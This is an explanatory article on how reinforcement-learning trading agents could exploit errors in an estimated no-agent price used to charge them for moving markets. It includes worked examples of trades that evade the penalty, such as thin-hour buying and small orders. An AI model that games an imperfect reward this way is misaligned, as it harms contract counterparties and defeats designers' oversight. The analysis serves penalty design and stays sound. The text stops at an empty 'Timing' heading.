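# How trading agents exploit errors in the estimated no-agent price used to penalise manipulation

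## A trading reward that charges for moving the price

Price impact is the change in a market price that a trader's own orders cause. On most modern exchanges, traders submit limit orders, each stating a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and the exchange keeps unfilled orders in a list called the order book. A trader who wants to buy immediately takes the cheapest offers in the book. When those run out, the trader has to take more expensive ones, and the next buyer faces a higher price. Other traders may also raise their prices because they suspect the buyer knows something. A small order in a busy market has almost no impact, but a large order or a long run of small ones can have a lot.

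For most traders, price impact is a cost, because each further unit they buy costs more and each further unit they sell brings in less. A few traders want price impact because they hold something that gains value when the price moves. An automated agent can also have a reason to move the price. Developers train many trading agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that raise a numerical score, the reward. If moving the price raises the reward, training will push the agent towards doing so.

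One remedy for manipulation is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the agent moved the price. Measuring this requires the no-agent price, which is the price that would have held if the agent had not traded. Nobody can observe that price in a live market, so a benchmark model has to estimate it. An agent that maximises its reward gains from some of that model's mistakes.

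### Paying to move a price

A small piece of algebra makes the two prices concrete. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, write the market price at step $t$ as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \sigma \xi_t$$

where $v_t$ is the quantity the agent buys in that step (negative for a sale), $f(v_t)$ is the lasting push its trade gives the price, and $\sigma \xi_t$ is a random shock that stands for everything else. The agent pays $S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$ for each unit, so it also bears a temporary premium that grows with the size of the order. To take the agent out, set every $v_t$ to zero. The price is then the starting price plus the shocks, and that is the no-agent price. Subtract it from the actual price and the shocks cancel, leaving the sum of the pushes. This remainder is the true displacement, $I(q)$ for an agent that trades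 a quantity $q$. The subtraction is easy here only because the modeller wrote down $f$ and drew the shocks. In a real market nobody knows either.

A trader has a reason to want displacement when it holds a tied position, meaning one whose payoff depends on the price it can move. Cash-settled derivatives are the standard example. Zhang (2019) describes them as contracts whose payments depend on a published figure derived from trades in an underlying asset, and lists contracts on oil, gas, gold, cattle and financial assets such as stocks. The published figure is the reference price. It is usually called a "benchmark" in finance, but that term could be confused with the benchmark model.

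In a made-up example, a trader holds a contract that pays 40 times the reference price. It quickly buys five units of the underlying asset, overpaying by 400 in total and raising the reference price by 30. The contract then pays 1,200 more than it would have, so the trader is 800 better off despite overpaying.

Regulators have pursued this sort of conduct in real markets. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, cite the alleged manipulation of closing spot rates for currencies in 2014 and of the VIX, an index of stock-market volatility, in 2018. US and UK regulators fined six banks over $5 billion for manipulating exchange rates. In the better-known LIBOR scandal, banks could shift an interest rate without trading because they reported it themselves. Partly for this reason, reformers replaced self-reported figures with ones computed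 from transactions. Transaction-based figures are harder to move, but the 2014 and 2018 allegations both concern figures of that kind.

### A simulated manipulator

Shearer and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, built a simulated market to study how this works trade by trade. Agents trade one security through a limit order book, one unit at a time, over 10,000 time steps. The security's underlying value varies randomly around a mean of 100,000. At the end, the simulator computes the reference price as the volume-weighted average of all transactions. Theorists had previously found this formula fairly robust to manipulation.

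The market has ten background traders and one manipulator. Each arrives at random times, about 50 per run on average, and can hold at most ten units long or short. The background traders follow a "zero-intelligence" rule, which economists use as a simple stand-in for human trading. On arrival, a background trader cancels its old order, estimates the security's value from a noisy observation, and adjusts the estimate for its private reasons to hold more or less of the security. It then offers to buy or sell one unit, with equal probability, at a price that leaves it a random profit margin. If an order already in the book would give it a large enough share of that profit, it trades against that order instead.

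The manipulator does nearly the same thing, but its final payoff is its trading surplus plus $\psi$ times the reference price, where $\psi$ is +40 or −40. Its position tied to the reference price is therefore four times the largest position it can hold in the security itself. To push the reference price up, it adds a fixed offset to every price it names, so it bids more than it thinks a unit is worth when buying and holds out for more when selling. To push the reference price down, it subtracts the offset. Shearer and colleagues let the manipulator choose among offsets of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, and let the background traders choose among five versions of their own rule. They then searched for equilibria, combinations in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. They used three environments that differed in volatility and quality of information, and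 sampled at least 50,000 runs for each combination of strategies. In every setting they explored, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator picked the offset of 2,500.

Manipulating lowered the manipulator's surplus from trading but raised its total surplus, because it gained more on the contract than it lost on the trades. The background traders also gained, because the manipulator traded with them at prices unfavourable to itself. The combined surplus from trading, including the manipulator's, fell because its overpayments drew the others into trades that did not give the units to whoever valued them most. The money for these gains comes from the people on the other side of the contract, whom the simulation leaves out. In the simplest case, a contract between two parties, the counterparty loses exactly what the manipulator gains on it.

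Because the background traders come out ahead, they have no reason to avoid the manipulator or to complain about it, so pressure from other traders does not curb the manipulation.

This manipulator followed a hand-written rule, which Shearer and colleagues say is not necessarily the most effective one. A later version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), removes that limitation by adding manipulation strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a neural network that chooses the actions. The background traders were still zero-intelligence. As before, the manipulator's surplus from the market fell, its surplus from the tied position rose by more, and the total surplus of everyone trading rose. The evidence comes only from simulations with one manipulator and traders who do not adapt during a run. Within those limits,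 it shows that an agent can learn to lose money on trades in order to gain on a contract.

### Building the charge

The manipulator's payoff in these markets has no term for the harm it does, so the obvious repair is to add one. Write $H$ for the size of the tied position, and suppose for simplicity that the contract settles at the market price, so that the same displacement drives both the payoff and the charge. The contract pays $H$ times the actual price, which is $H$ times the no-agent price plus $H \cdot I(q)$. Nothing the agent does alters the no-agent price, so only $H \cdot I(q)$ matters to its choices. Against that stands the trading cost $C(q)$, what the agent loses by buying above the no-agent price or selling below it. The charge comes last:

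$$\text{reward} = H \cdot I(q) - C(q) - w \cdot |\hat{I}(q)|$$

Here $\hat{I}(q)$ is the measured displacement, the actual price minus the benchmark model's estimate of the no-agent price. The penalty weight $w$ is the deduction per unit of measured displacement.

Suppose the benchmark model is perfect, so that measured and true displacement are equal. Take $H$ positive. An agent that pushes the price up earns

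$$(H - w) \cdot I(q) - C(q)$$

At $w = H$ the first term vanishes and the agent is left with only its trading cost. At any higher weight it loses more. If it pushes the price down, it loses on the contract and also pays the charge. Doing nothing earns zero, so at these weights the agent never gains by moving the price. With the earlier numbers and a weight of 40, the agent gains 1,200 on the contract, the charge cancels that gain, and the agent loses the 400 it overpaid.

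The argument holds only if $C(q)$ is zero or more, which is not always true. Tsaknaki and colleagues study a market in which an order's lasting effect on the price grows less than in proportion to its size. They prove that an agent in such a market can sometimes start and end with no position, trade back and forth in between, and make money on average purely from its own effect on the price. The trading cost of such a round trip is negative. A weight equal to $H$ then cancels the gain on the contract but leaves the trading profit, so the designer would have to set $w$ higher or rule out such round trips by other means.

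A very high $w$ also heavily penalises agents that trade for ordinary reasons, because their trades move the price too. The absolute value makes the effect lopsided. At $w = H$, if such an agent has a positive tied position and buys, its contract gain and the charge cancel out, but if it sells, it loses on the contract and pays the charge as well.

### The impact gap

Suppose the benchmark model estimates the no-agent price at 100,012 when it is really 100,000. The agent's five purchases take the actual price to 100,030, so the true displacement is 30 but the measured displacement is 18. At a weight of 40, the charge is 720 and the agent's reward is 1,200 − 400 − 720 = 80, so the agent is again rewarded for moving the price.

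The difference between true and measured displacement, 12 in this example, is the impact gap. Writing it out in prices shows what it consists of:

$$I(q) - \hat{I}(q) = (P - P_0) - (P - \hat{P}_0) = \hat{P}_0 - P_0$$

where $P$ is the actual price, $P_0$ the no-agent price and $\hat{P}_0$ the model's estimate of it. The actual price drops out. The gap is simply the error in the estimated no-agent price, and an agent that profits from a high price benefits when the model concludes that the price would have been high anyway. At $w = H$, and as long as measured displacement is not negative, the reward reduces to

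$$H \cdot (\text{impact gap}) - C(q)$$

so the agent no longer earns anything from displacement as such. Everything it can earn on the contract comes from the model's error.

Raising the weight is not a reliable fix, because no model underestimates displacement by the same fraction on every trade. If the model always captured 60% of the true displacement, raising the weight from 40 to about 67 would restore the original guarantee. But if it captures only 5% for some way of trading, the weight has to be 800, and the purchase in the example is then charged 14,400 for an effect on the contract of 1,200. If the model completely misses the displacement from some way of trading, no weight is enough.

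An agent can enlarge the gap in two ways. It can look for trade sizes, timings and order types whose effect the model underestimates, without altering the model or its data. If it can influence the model's inputs, such as recent prices, other traders' orders, related assets or news, it can also shift the estimate of the no-agent price directly.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) shows how the second route could arise. In its simulation, a trading agent trained by deep reinforcement learning also controlled a language model that could post to a social media feed read by other traders. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. The simulation had no benchmark model estimating the no-agent price. But a benchmark model that took sentiment as an input would treat the agent's cheerful posts as independent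 of the agent and estimate a higher no-agent price, so the agent would be penalised less for a rise it had caused itself.

### Paired simulation

In a simulator, the no-agent price can be computed. Simulated markets use a random number generator that always produces the same draws from the same starting number, called the seed. The market can therefore be run twice from the same seed, once with the agent and once without it. The difference between the two prices is the true displacement in that simulator. With the price equation above, this method is exact. In a market with many simulated traders, the two runs can also drift apart for reasons unrelated to price impact, because if all the traders draw from a single stream of random numbers, one extra order can change which trader gets which draw. Giving each trader its own stream avoids most of this.

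In the Michigan comparison, Shearer and colleagues instead compared equilibria in which the manipulator manipulates with equilibria in which it trades normally. The manipulator was present in both, and the other traders could change their strategies between them. This is the right comparison for determining who gains and who loses, but it does not yield a no-agent price.

Paired simulation lets a designer train an agent on the exact charge, or check a benchmark model by comparing its estimate with the true no-agent price to measure the impact gap. However, the results apply to the simulated traders, who may react differently from real ones. In the Michigan market, for example, each background trader estimates the security's value from its own observations and never from the prices at which others trade. A manipulator's purchase can use up the best offer in the book, but it doesn't raise other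 traders' estimates of the security's value. Real traders do infer value from trading prices, so a paired run in that market would leave out this channel of price impact.

There is also direct evidence that traders of this type are a weak stand-in for real ones. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman took equilibria among a small set of zero-intelligence strategies and used reinforcement learning to search a much larger space, where it found profitable deviations. Traders with money at stake would presumably find some of them too, and would then stop behaving as the simulation assumes. The simulated market can also be unrealistic in cruder ways. In *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), a toolkit for training agents in a simulated exchange, an agent learning to execute a large order cheaply showed occasional upward spikes in reward, which the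 developers attributed to rare unrealistic behaviour of the synthetic market. Nothing suggests that the agent had learned to seek out those moments, but an agent trained with a longer or harder search might well do so. The true displacement from a paired run would then be no guide to what the same trades would do on a real exchange.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a trading agent on a reward that deducts an estimated displacement, recorded the true displacement alongside, and measured how much the agent gains from the difference. Relevant work is scattered across finance, law and machine learning, so such an experiment could easily have escaped notice. But in July 2026 Tsaknaki and colleagues still listed explicit no-manipulation constraints for trading algorithms as future research, which is consistent with there being none.

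The case that agents would exploit the gap therefore rests on evidence from related work. The Michigan simulations provide evidence of an incentive. Market microstructure, the study of how trading mechanisms form prices, gives reasons to expect errors in the estimate, such as hidden causes that move both trading and price. Research on reward over-optimisation, mostly outside finance, provides evidence of how training affects errors of this general kind. In over-optimisation, training against an imperfect score raises the score while worsening what it is meant to measure.

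The nearest results from a trading setting come from Tsaknaki and colleagues, who trained an agent by deep reinforcement learning for 500 episodes in the market described above. The agent faced no penalty for price impact and had to end each episode with no holdings. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. At medium volatility, this earned a small but statistically significant average profit of 0.0005 in the model's units over 1,000 test runs (p = 0.01). At high volatility, the profit was not statistically significant.

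The reward credited the agent at each step with the price of what it bought, whereas a cash account would have debited it, so buying was rewarded from the start. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first. In both cases the reward favoured trading in one direction, and the rule about final holdings forced the closing trade. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of an agent discovering manipulation than its headline result suggests.

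In another arm of the same study, a conventional optimiser replaced the agent that learned by trial. It received the correct form of the price model, with parameters estimated from 500 simulated large orders, and computed the round trip that looked most profitable. At medium volatility, that plan lost 0.26 on average across 100 repetitions, while the plan computed from the true parameters gained 0.0025 on average, which was not statistically significant. The estimate of the temporary premium had a standard error about as large as the premium itself. The optimiser probably traded heavily whenever the estimate was too low, then paid the true premium. An optimiser that searches against an estimate of price impact can therefore choose trades for which the estimate is badly wrong, without anyone intending it. The trader bore the loss in that experiment because it relied on the estimate, but when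 the estimate sets the charge, a similar understatement lets the trader keep money it should have been charged.

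## Why the no-agent price is hard to estimate

The optimiser that lost money in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment had too few simulated orders to estimate price impact well, and more orders would have helped. In a real market, part of the error would remain no matter how many trades the designer recorded. Whatever prompts a trade often moves the price as well, so a record of trades and prices mixes the effect of the trade with the effect of what prompted it.

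### Predicting a price and imposing a trade

Suppose the recorded price tends to rise by 1.5 when traders buy one extra unit. *Order flow and price formation* (Lillo, 2021), a survey of the field, lists three explanations for this kind of pattern. Buyers may have private information, which other traders infer from the purchases and build into their own prices. Buyers may instead be good at forecasting short-term price moves, and their orders need not affect the price at all. Or supply and demand may fluctuate for reasons unrelated to information, and the purchases push the price up mechanically.

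A forecaster who sees an extra unit bought should expect the price to rise by 1.5, whichever explanation is right. But the charge should cover only the rise that the agent's own purchase caused. If the whole pattern came from skilful forecasting, a purchase made for no reason would not move the price.

In the standard notation, $Y$ is the price and $A$ is order flow, the balance of buying over selling. $E[Y \mid A]$ is the expected price after observing a given order flow, while $E[Y \mid do(A)]$ is the expected price if someone imposes that order flow on the market. The two can differ when a hidden cause affects both trading and price, which is called confounding.

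Two made-up markets show why more data does not help. In the first, each extra unit bought raises the price by 1.5 and there is no hidden information. In the second, each unit raises the price by only 0.5, but half the variance in order flow comes from traders acting on hidden news, and the news adds another 2 to the price for every unit those traders buy. Each extra unit observed in the second market includes, on average, half a unit of news-driven buying, so the average price rise observed per unit is also 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. If all the random variation is normally distributed, and the remaining noise in the price differs by the right amount, the two markets produce identical statistics, and no amount of data can be used to tell them apart. Statisticians call the causal effect unidentified in this case.

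If the designer is in the market without news but assumes the one with news, the benchmark model will measure only a third of the true displacement. With a penalty weight equal to the tied position, the agent then keeps two-thirds of its gain on the contract, minus its trading cost. The opposite mistake makes the charge three times too high, which leaves no profit in manipulation but overcharges agents with honest reasons to trade.

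To choose between the two markets, the designer needs something besides the record, such as trades made at random as an experiment or an assumption about how much hidden information there is.

### A market with a dial for hidden information

Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models*, built an artificial market in which they could set the strength of the hidden cause. Three quantities evolve together:

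$$dU = -\theta_U U\,dt + \sigma_U\,dW_U$$

$$dA = (-\theta_A A + wU)\,dt + \sigma_A\,dW_A$$

$$dY = (-\theta_Y Y + \lambda A + \gamma U)\,dt + \sigma_Y\,dW_Y$$

$U$ is the hidden informed flow, $A$ is the visible order flow, and $Y$ is the price. Each drifts back towards zero at its own rate $\theta$ and receives random shocks of size $\sigma$. Informed traders trade, so $U$ feeds into $A$ with strength $w$ (not the penalty weight here). Order flow pushes the price with strength $\lambda$, which is the mechanical price impact that a charge should measure. Information also affects the price directly, with strength $\gamma$, whether or not anyone trades on it.

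The obvious way to estimate price impact is to regress price on order flow and read off the slope. Thumm and Chen derive how much of that naive slope comes from confounding:

$$\text{bias}(\gamma) = \frac{\gamma}{\theta_A + \theta_Y}\left[\frac{\text{Cov}(A,U)}{\text{Var}(A)} + \frac{w}{\theta_U + \theta_Y}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(A)}\right]$$

The covariance term arises because order flow tends to be high when information is pushing the price up. The term with $w$ arises because information that has already raised the price continues to attract more buying. The bias is proportional to $\gamma$. It is also zero when $w$ is zero, because order flow then doesn't reflect informed trading.

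Even without confounding, the naive slope is wrong because the price responds slowly. If someone holds order flow constant, the price rises until its pull towards zero balances the push from the flow, ending up $\lambda/\theta_Y$ higher per unit of flow. In the historical record, order flow changes before the price has caught up, so even with no informed traders the regression slope is $\lambda/(\theta_Y + \theta_A)$, which is always smaller. Thumm and Chen call this a filtering effect, since the slow price smooths out fluctuations in flow.

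They then simulated a market in which informed traders accounted for 70% of the variance in order flow. At $\gamma = 0$, where only filtering operates, the naive slope was about 43% below the causal effect. At $\gamma = 2$, the top of their range, confounding had raised it to about 68% above the causal effect. The slope rose with $\gamma$ at a rate within 2% of the formula's prediction. A straight line between the endpoints crosses the causal effect at a $\gamma$ of about 0.8, where the unrelated errors from filtering and confounding cancel.

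The percentages depend on the parameters Thumm and Chen chose, and a real market could fall anywhere on such a line or off it. But the pattern means that a benchmark model using the naive slope would charge too little in markets with little hidden information and too much in markets with a lot. At $\gamma = 0$, with the penalty weight equal to the tied position, an agent that continued buying would keep about 43% of its contract gain before trading costs. A model that was right on average across markets would not prevent this, because an agent that could recognise the low-information periods would push the price then.

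Instead of estimating the slope, a designer could forecast the no-agent price from data recorded before the agent's trades. Hidden information then helps the agent in a different way. Suppose the agent knows of bad news that is missing from the benchmark model's data, and it buys heavily enough to offset most of the fall the news would have caused. The forecast, made without the news, is close to the actual price, so the measured displacement is close to zero even though the purchases are holding the price well above the true no-agent price.

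### How far a causal model gets

As a remedy, Thumm and Chen trained a neural network on a very large number of these artificial markets, each with its own strength of confounding and price impact. The network receives the order flow and price up to some moment and a description of a trade about to be imposed, but never the hidden flow. It then predicts the price that follows the trade. The correct answers for training come from paired simulation of each market.

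The network's average error ranged from −0.23 to +0.16, in units of the simulated price, across nine strengths of confounding with 500 test markets at each. For comparison, its average response to an imposed trade at $\gamma = 1$ was 0.60. Its average error was about −0.06 at $\gamma = 1$ and +0.16 at $\gamma = 2$, so the larger understatements evidently occurred when confounding was weak. Simpler methods did as well or better in those markets, but from $\gamma = 1$ upwards the network beat every other method that didn't require the market's true parameters.

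The network does not avoid the identification problem. Thumm and Chen state explicitly that they make up for what the data cannot show by building assumptions about how markets work into the training examples. When they retrained the same network on generic simulated processes, it stopped responding to the imposed trade, and its predictions matched those of an otherwise identical network that had never been given a description of the trade. In another test, they added sudden jumps to the hidden information. The resulting network fitted its own training markets well, but its response to trades in other markets shrank by a factor of three to eight, because a jump in information could also explain a sudden price move. A designer who picks the benchmark model with the best forecasts could therefore choose one that penalises the agent for only a small fraction of the true price displacement.

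The best test of the original network was in ABIDES, the simulated exchange on which ABIDES-Gym runs. Thumm and Chen added an agent that bought or sold steadily for 15 minutes and accounted for roughly 25–40% of trading. They then replayed the same seed with a copy of the agent that placed no orders, so that the other traders drew the same random numbers. Across 1,000 held-out runs, the measured price impact averaged +0.28 standard deviations of the earlier price (95% interval 0.05 to 0.50). The network's response, measured against its uninformed twin, averaged +0.38 (0.34 to 0.42).

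That is about the right size, with no retraining, but the narrow interval reflects only how precisely Thumm and Chen measured the difference between two networks, not accuracy in a particular run. The effect of the trades varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.6, about thirteen times the average, which is too much noise to check individual predictions. The network's nominal 80% ranges contained the true outcome only 32% of the time. In a smaller exploratory test, the response fell to +0.10 when Thumm and Chen described the same orders as fixing order flow at a level instead of adding to it.

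They also tested the network on real markets, using about 2,300 sudden bursts of one-sided trading in cryptocurrency futures and 3,802 in Nasdaq shares. Giving the network information about a burst brought its average prediction closer to the price that followed. But when they gave it fake bursts at quiet moments in Bitcoin trading, it predicted price moves that didn't happen, with an average error of +1.35 standard deviations. Nobody can rerun a real market without the burst, and traders may have kept buying afterwards for their own reasons. Thumm and Chen conclude that the results are consistent with price impact but cannot prove that the network has isolated it.

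A second version of the network was much better at tracking how impact builds up over a long order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 against measured impact in Bitcoin. Its predictions still had to be multiplied by a constant that differed between markets, around 0.5 for cryptocurrencies and 0.28 for Nasdaq shares. Thumm and Chen fitted the cryptocurrency constant to observed price changes, so any confounding in those changes also affects the constant. This is a serious problem for a charge, because an error in the constant changes every deduction in the same proportion.

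### Orders that belong together

Large investors usually split a large order into many small ones, which together are called a metaorder. An agent with a big tied position may well do the same, so the benchmark model has to predict the effect of the whole series. This is difficult with public data because exchanges publish trades without names. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) point out in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* that it is almost impossible to tell which trades belong to the same metaorder.

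The designer knows which orders its own agent sent, but lacks a large stock of other people's metaorders from which to learn how the market responds. Banks and funds keep records of their own metaorders, but each set reflects one firm's style of trading, and the firm usually traded because it expected the price to move. Even a fully labelled record shows only who traded, not why.

In *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?*, Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a modeller uses only public data. They fitted two linked equations to a month of Nasdaq trading in Amazon and Microsoft shares. One predicts price changes from current and past order flow, and the other predicts order flow from its own past, up to 4,000 trades back. They then added an imaginary metaorder of 1,000 equal purchases and calculated the average price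 path.

In studies of real metaorders, the price rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and falls part of the way back once the order is complete. The fitted model produced an almost straight rise with hardly any fall. With the longest memory, the modelled Amazon price kept rising after the last purchase. A neural network fitted to the Microsoft data produced much the same error, so the error did not come from the simplicity of the equations.

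The difficulty seems to arise because buy orders tend to follow buy orders, and a statistical model fitted to that pattern implies that each purchase triggers more. Naviglio and colleagues favour an older explanation by Lillo, Mike and Farmer, in which most of the clustering comes from metaorders. The next purchase arrives because the same trader decided some time ago to buy a lot. This is confounding again, and the hidden cause is the trader's original decision, which somebody else's new metaorder would not change. In London Stock Exchange data that identifies member firms, trades by the same firm cluster far more strongly than trades by different firms, which supports this explanation.

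When Naviglio and colleagues switched off the triggering, the price path looked more realistic and its peak was about half as high. They suspect that the true amount of triggering is somewhere between none and full, and add a parameter for the share of a metaorder that draws in other orders. The record of prices and trades does not determine that share, so the designer has to assume a value. If the designer assumes full triggering and there is none, the charge is about twice what it should be, while assuming none when the agent's purchases do draw in other buyers may produce a charge that covers only about half of the displacement.

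Maitrier and colleagues found a simple way to get realistic averages from public data. They randomly assign each trade to one of a few imaginary traders and treat each trader's run of purchases or sales as a metaorder. Millions of these invented metaorders reproduce the known regularities, including the square-root law, under which price impact grows with the square root of a metaorder's size. They take this as strong evidence that short-term impact is mechanical and does not come from traders revealing information.

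The result counts against explanations that depend on what each individual trader knows, because the random assignment scrambles that. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on information that many traders share. If good news makes half the market buy, the purchases still coincide with the price rise after the names are shuffled. A designer can use the method to check the shape of a benchmark model's average price path. But because the method uses only trades that happened, it cannot show what the price would have been on a given afternoon without the agent.

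### Simulators trained on recorded orders

Recent generative models imitate order flow well, so one could try to avoid these problems by training a simulator on real orders and using it for paired simulation. TradeFM, for instance, was trained on billions of trades and reproduces many statistical features of real markets. But as Thumm and Chen point out, such a model predicts what usually comes next and has no way to represent a trade imposed from outside.

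A simulator trained on past trades treats the agent's purchase like any other purchase in its training data. Many of those purchases were part of metaorders or followed good news, so the simulator generates more buying and a higher price after the agent buys, as Naviglio and colleagues' neural network does. Using the same seed to simulate the market with and without the agent's purchase removes random noise from the comparison. The estimated effect on the price then looks exact, but the shared seed doesn't make it causal.

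For ordinary purchases this error probably makes the charge too high, but the agent can choose which purchases to make. Suppose a pattern of small buy orders appears in the data mostly when traders buy into a falling market. The simulator will associate that pattern with further falls, so it will understate how much the orders raise the price and may even predict that they lower it. An agent training against the simulator would have a strong incentive to find such patterns.

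In ABIDES and similar simulators, the designers write the traders' rules, so adding or removing an agent is a real intervention. The resulting no-agent price holds for those rules, with the limits described earlier.

### India's measurement of Jane Street's trades

Regulators face the same problem, even with records the public never sees. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order accusing Jane Street, a US trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. In the order, which is attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's circular *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), SEBI attributed price moves to the firm partly through changes in the last traded price.

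The order's main example is 17 January 2024. That morning the firm bought about 43.7 billion rupees of the index's shares and futures on those shares. At the same time it used options to build a position that would gain if the index fell and was more than seven times as large. It sold nearly all the shares and futures later that day. SEBI alleges that the purchases propped up the index, which let the firm buy and sell options at better prices.

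SEBI measured the effect by comparing the price of each of the firm's trades with the price of the trade just before it and adding up the differences. For the firm's morning purchases of ICICI Bank shares, the differences added up to +1,652.85 rupees. The share price fell by 6.45 rupees over the period, from 994.20 to 987.75, and SEBI assigned the remainder, −1,659.30 rupees, to everyone else. The same calculation for the whole index gives +49,047.61 points for the firm and −49,194.31 for the rest of the market.

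These totals cannot be displacements, because subtracting the firm's figure from the actual price would put ICICI Bank's no-agent price at about −665 rupees. The index's no-agent level would also be negative, since the actual index never rose above 47,213 that day.

The sums grow large because prices bounce between the best offer to sell and the best bid to buy. Suppose these are 100.00 and 99.95. A firm that buys at 100.00 just after someone sells at 99.95 adds +0.05 to its sum, and the next seller adds −0.05 to the rest of the market's. After a thousand repetitions the firm has +50 and the others have −50, although the price has not moved overall. The method also ignores how other traders react to the purchases and how quickly each purchase's effect fades.

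SEBI used the totals as a sign of strong upward pressure, together with the firm's share of trading (15–25% in most of the stocks) and the timing of its options trades. It did not present the totals as an estimate of the no-agent price. They are reasonable evidence that the firm was willing to pay above the last price, but they do not show how far its buying moved the index.

Jane Street denies manipulation and describes its trades as conventional index arbitrage, which profits from price differences between an index and its components. According to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, the firm's counsel also argued in October 2026 that the bank shares had sometimes moved against its trades. But ICICI Bank's shares could have fallen while the firm was buying and still ended the morning higher than they would have without those purchases. Like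 SEBI's totals, the firm's argument uses observed prices without estimating what prices would have been if the firm had not traded.

Two earlier reviews, by the exchange and by SEBI's surveillance department, reportedly found no proof that Jane Street had influenced index prices to benefit its options (Mint, *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*). Jane Street has asked why two SEBI departments drew different conclusions from the same trading data. SEBI has refused to hand over the surveillance report, so outsiders cannot compare the reasoning.

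The firm has appealed for more documents, including order logs with counterparties, times, prices and quantities. *Jane Street appeal* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that the Securities Appellate Tribunal reserved its decision on that request on 21 October 2026. SEBI told the tribunal that its investigation was still under way.

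## Trades whose price impact the model understates

A benchmark model that estimates price impact correctly on average can still under-penalise an agent that chooses when to trade. In a made-up market, each lot bought raises the price by 1 cent in busy hours and by 2 cents in thin hours, when fewer orders wait in the book. Busy hours account for 80% of the recorded trades, so a designer who pools the data finds an average impact of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 cents a lot. The benchmark model then estimates the no-agent price by subtracting 1.2 cents from the actual price for every lot the agent has bought.

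The agent has a tied position of 100, so a rise of 1 cent is worth 100 cents to it. The penalty weight is 125, and buying $q$ lots costs $2.5q^2$ cents. In busy hours each lot adds 100 cents to the contract and 125 × 1.2 = 150 cents to the charge, so the agent does best to stay out. In thin hours the charge is the same but each lot adds 200 cents to the contract. That leaves

$$(200 - 150)q - 2.5q^2 = 50q - 2.5q^2$$

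which is largest at 10 lots. The agent moves the price by 20 cents, the model measures 12, and the agent keeps 2,000 − 1,500 − 250 = 250 cents.

The estimate fails because the agent trades at different times from the people whose trades went into the average. The designer's arithmetic is correct, a longer record would still give 1.2, and there is no confounding. The agent can exploit the error without knowing how the model works, because it can try buying at different hours and training will favour the hours that score well.

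### How much error a weight can absorb

Leaving trading costs aside, moving the price pays when the gain on the contract exceeds the charge, $H \cdot I > w \cdot \hat{I}$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$\frac{I}{\hat{I}} > \frac{w}{H}$$

In thin hours the left side is 20/12, or about 1.67, and the right side is 1.25. A weight 25% above the tied position is enough if the model misses up to a fifth of the displacement, but in thin hours this model misses two-fifths. Raising the weight above about 167 stops this manipulation, but then a lot bought in busy hours incurs a charge of 200 cents for an effect worth 100 cents on the contract.

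In the example, trading costs limit how much the agent buys but don't stop it from buying, because they rise with the square of the order and the first lot costs only 2.5 cents. A fixed cost per lot, such as part of the gap between the best bid and the best offer, would stop the agent from trading in the thin hours if it were more than 50 cents.

The ratio is infinite for any trade whose displacement the model misses entirely, so no weight can stop that trade. To set the weight, the designer needs an upper bound on the ratio across all trades open to the agent. The usual measures of fit average over trades that other people made, and few of those may resemble the trades the agent settles on.

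### Order size

Fitting busy and thin hours separately would repair the model in the example. The same trouble can return with any other feature of a trade, and researchers have studied order size most closely. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, fitted a model to about 190,000 metaorders that the investment firm Capital Fund Management executed in futures markets between 2012 and 2022. The average metaorder was about 0.1% of a day's trading volume and took two and a half hours. The model has two equations:

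$$dJ_t = -\frac{1}{\tau}J_t\,dt + dQ_t, \qquad I_t = \lambda\,\text{sign}(J_t)\,|J_t|^c$$

$Q$ is the firm's position, and $J$ is a running total of its recent trades in which older trades count for less. The time scale $\tau$ sets how slowly their weight decays. Price impact $I$ is $J$ raised to the power $c$ and multiplied by a scale $\lambda$. At $c = 1$, doubling $J$ doubles the impact, and at $c = 0.5$ the impact follows the square-root law. The best fit was $c = 0.48$, with a standard error of 0.025. Hey and colleagues treat the price moves during these orders as impact because the forecasts behind the orders mostly looked more than a day ahead, which is a reason to expect little confounding but does not test for it.

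Using $c = 1$ instead halves $R^2$, the share of the variation in price changes that the model explains, so a designer who compares fits would notice that a linear model does worse. Linear models are convenient, however, and a designer might keep one anyway. Suppose it matches the true impact at some typical order size $q_0$, and the square-root law holds. Then for an order of size $q$,

$$\frac{I}{\hat{I}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_0}{q}}$$

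An order a quarter of the typical size moves the price by twice what the model estimates. With the penalty weight at 1.25 times the tied position, any order below 64% of the typical size is profitable before trading costs. The most profitable order is 16% of the typical size, and the agent keeps half of its gain on the contract after the penalty. The formula gives very large ratios of actual to estimated impact for very small orders, but the smallest metaorders in the data are 0.01% of daily volume, and impact may behave differently below that size.

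A model that is too concave understates the price impact of large orders. If the true exponent is 0.5 and the model uses 0.4, the ratio of true to modelled impact passes 1.25 only at about nine times the typical order size, where trading costs are probably high. An error of 0.1 is four times the standard error in Hey and colleagues' fit. With data as good as theirs, a designer could probably keep the ratio for order size within bounds.

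### Timing

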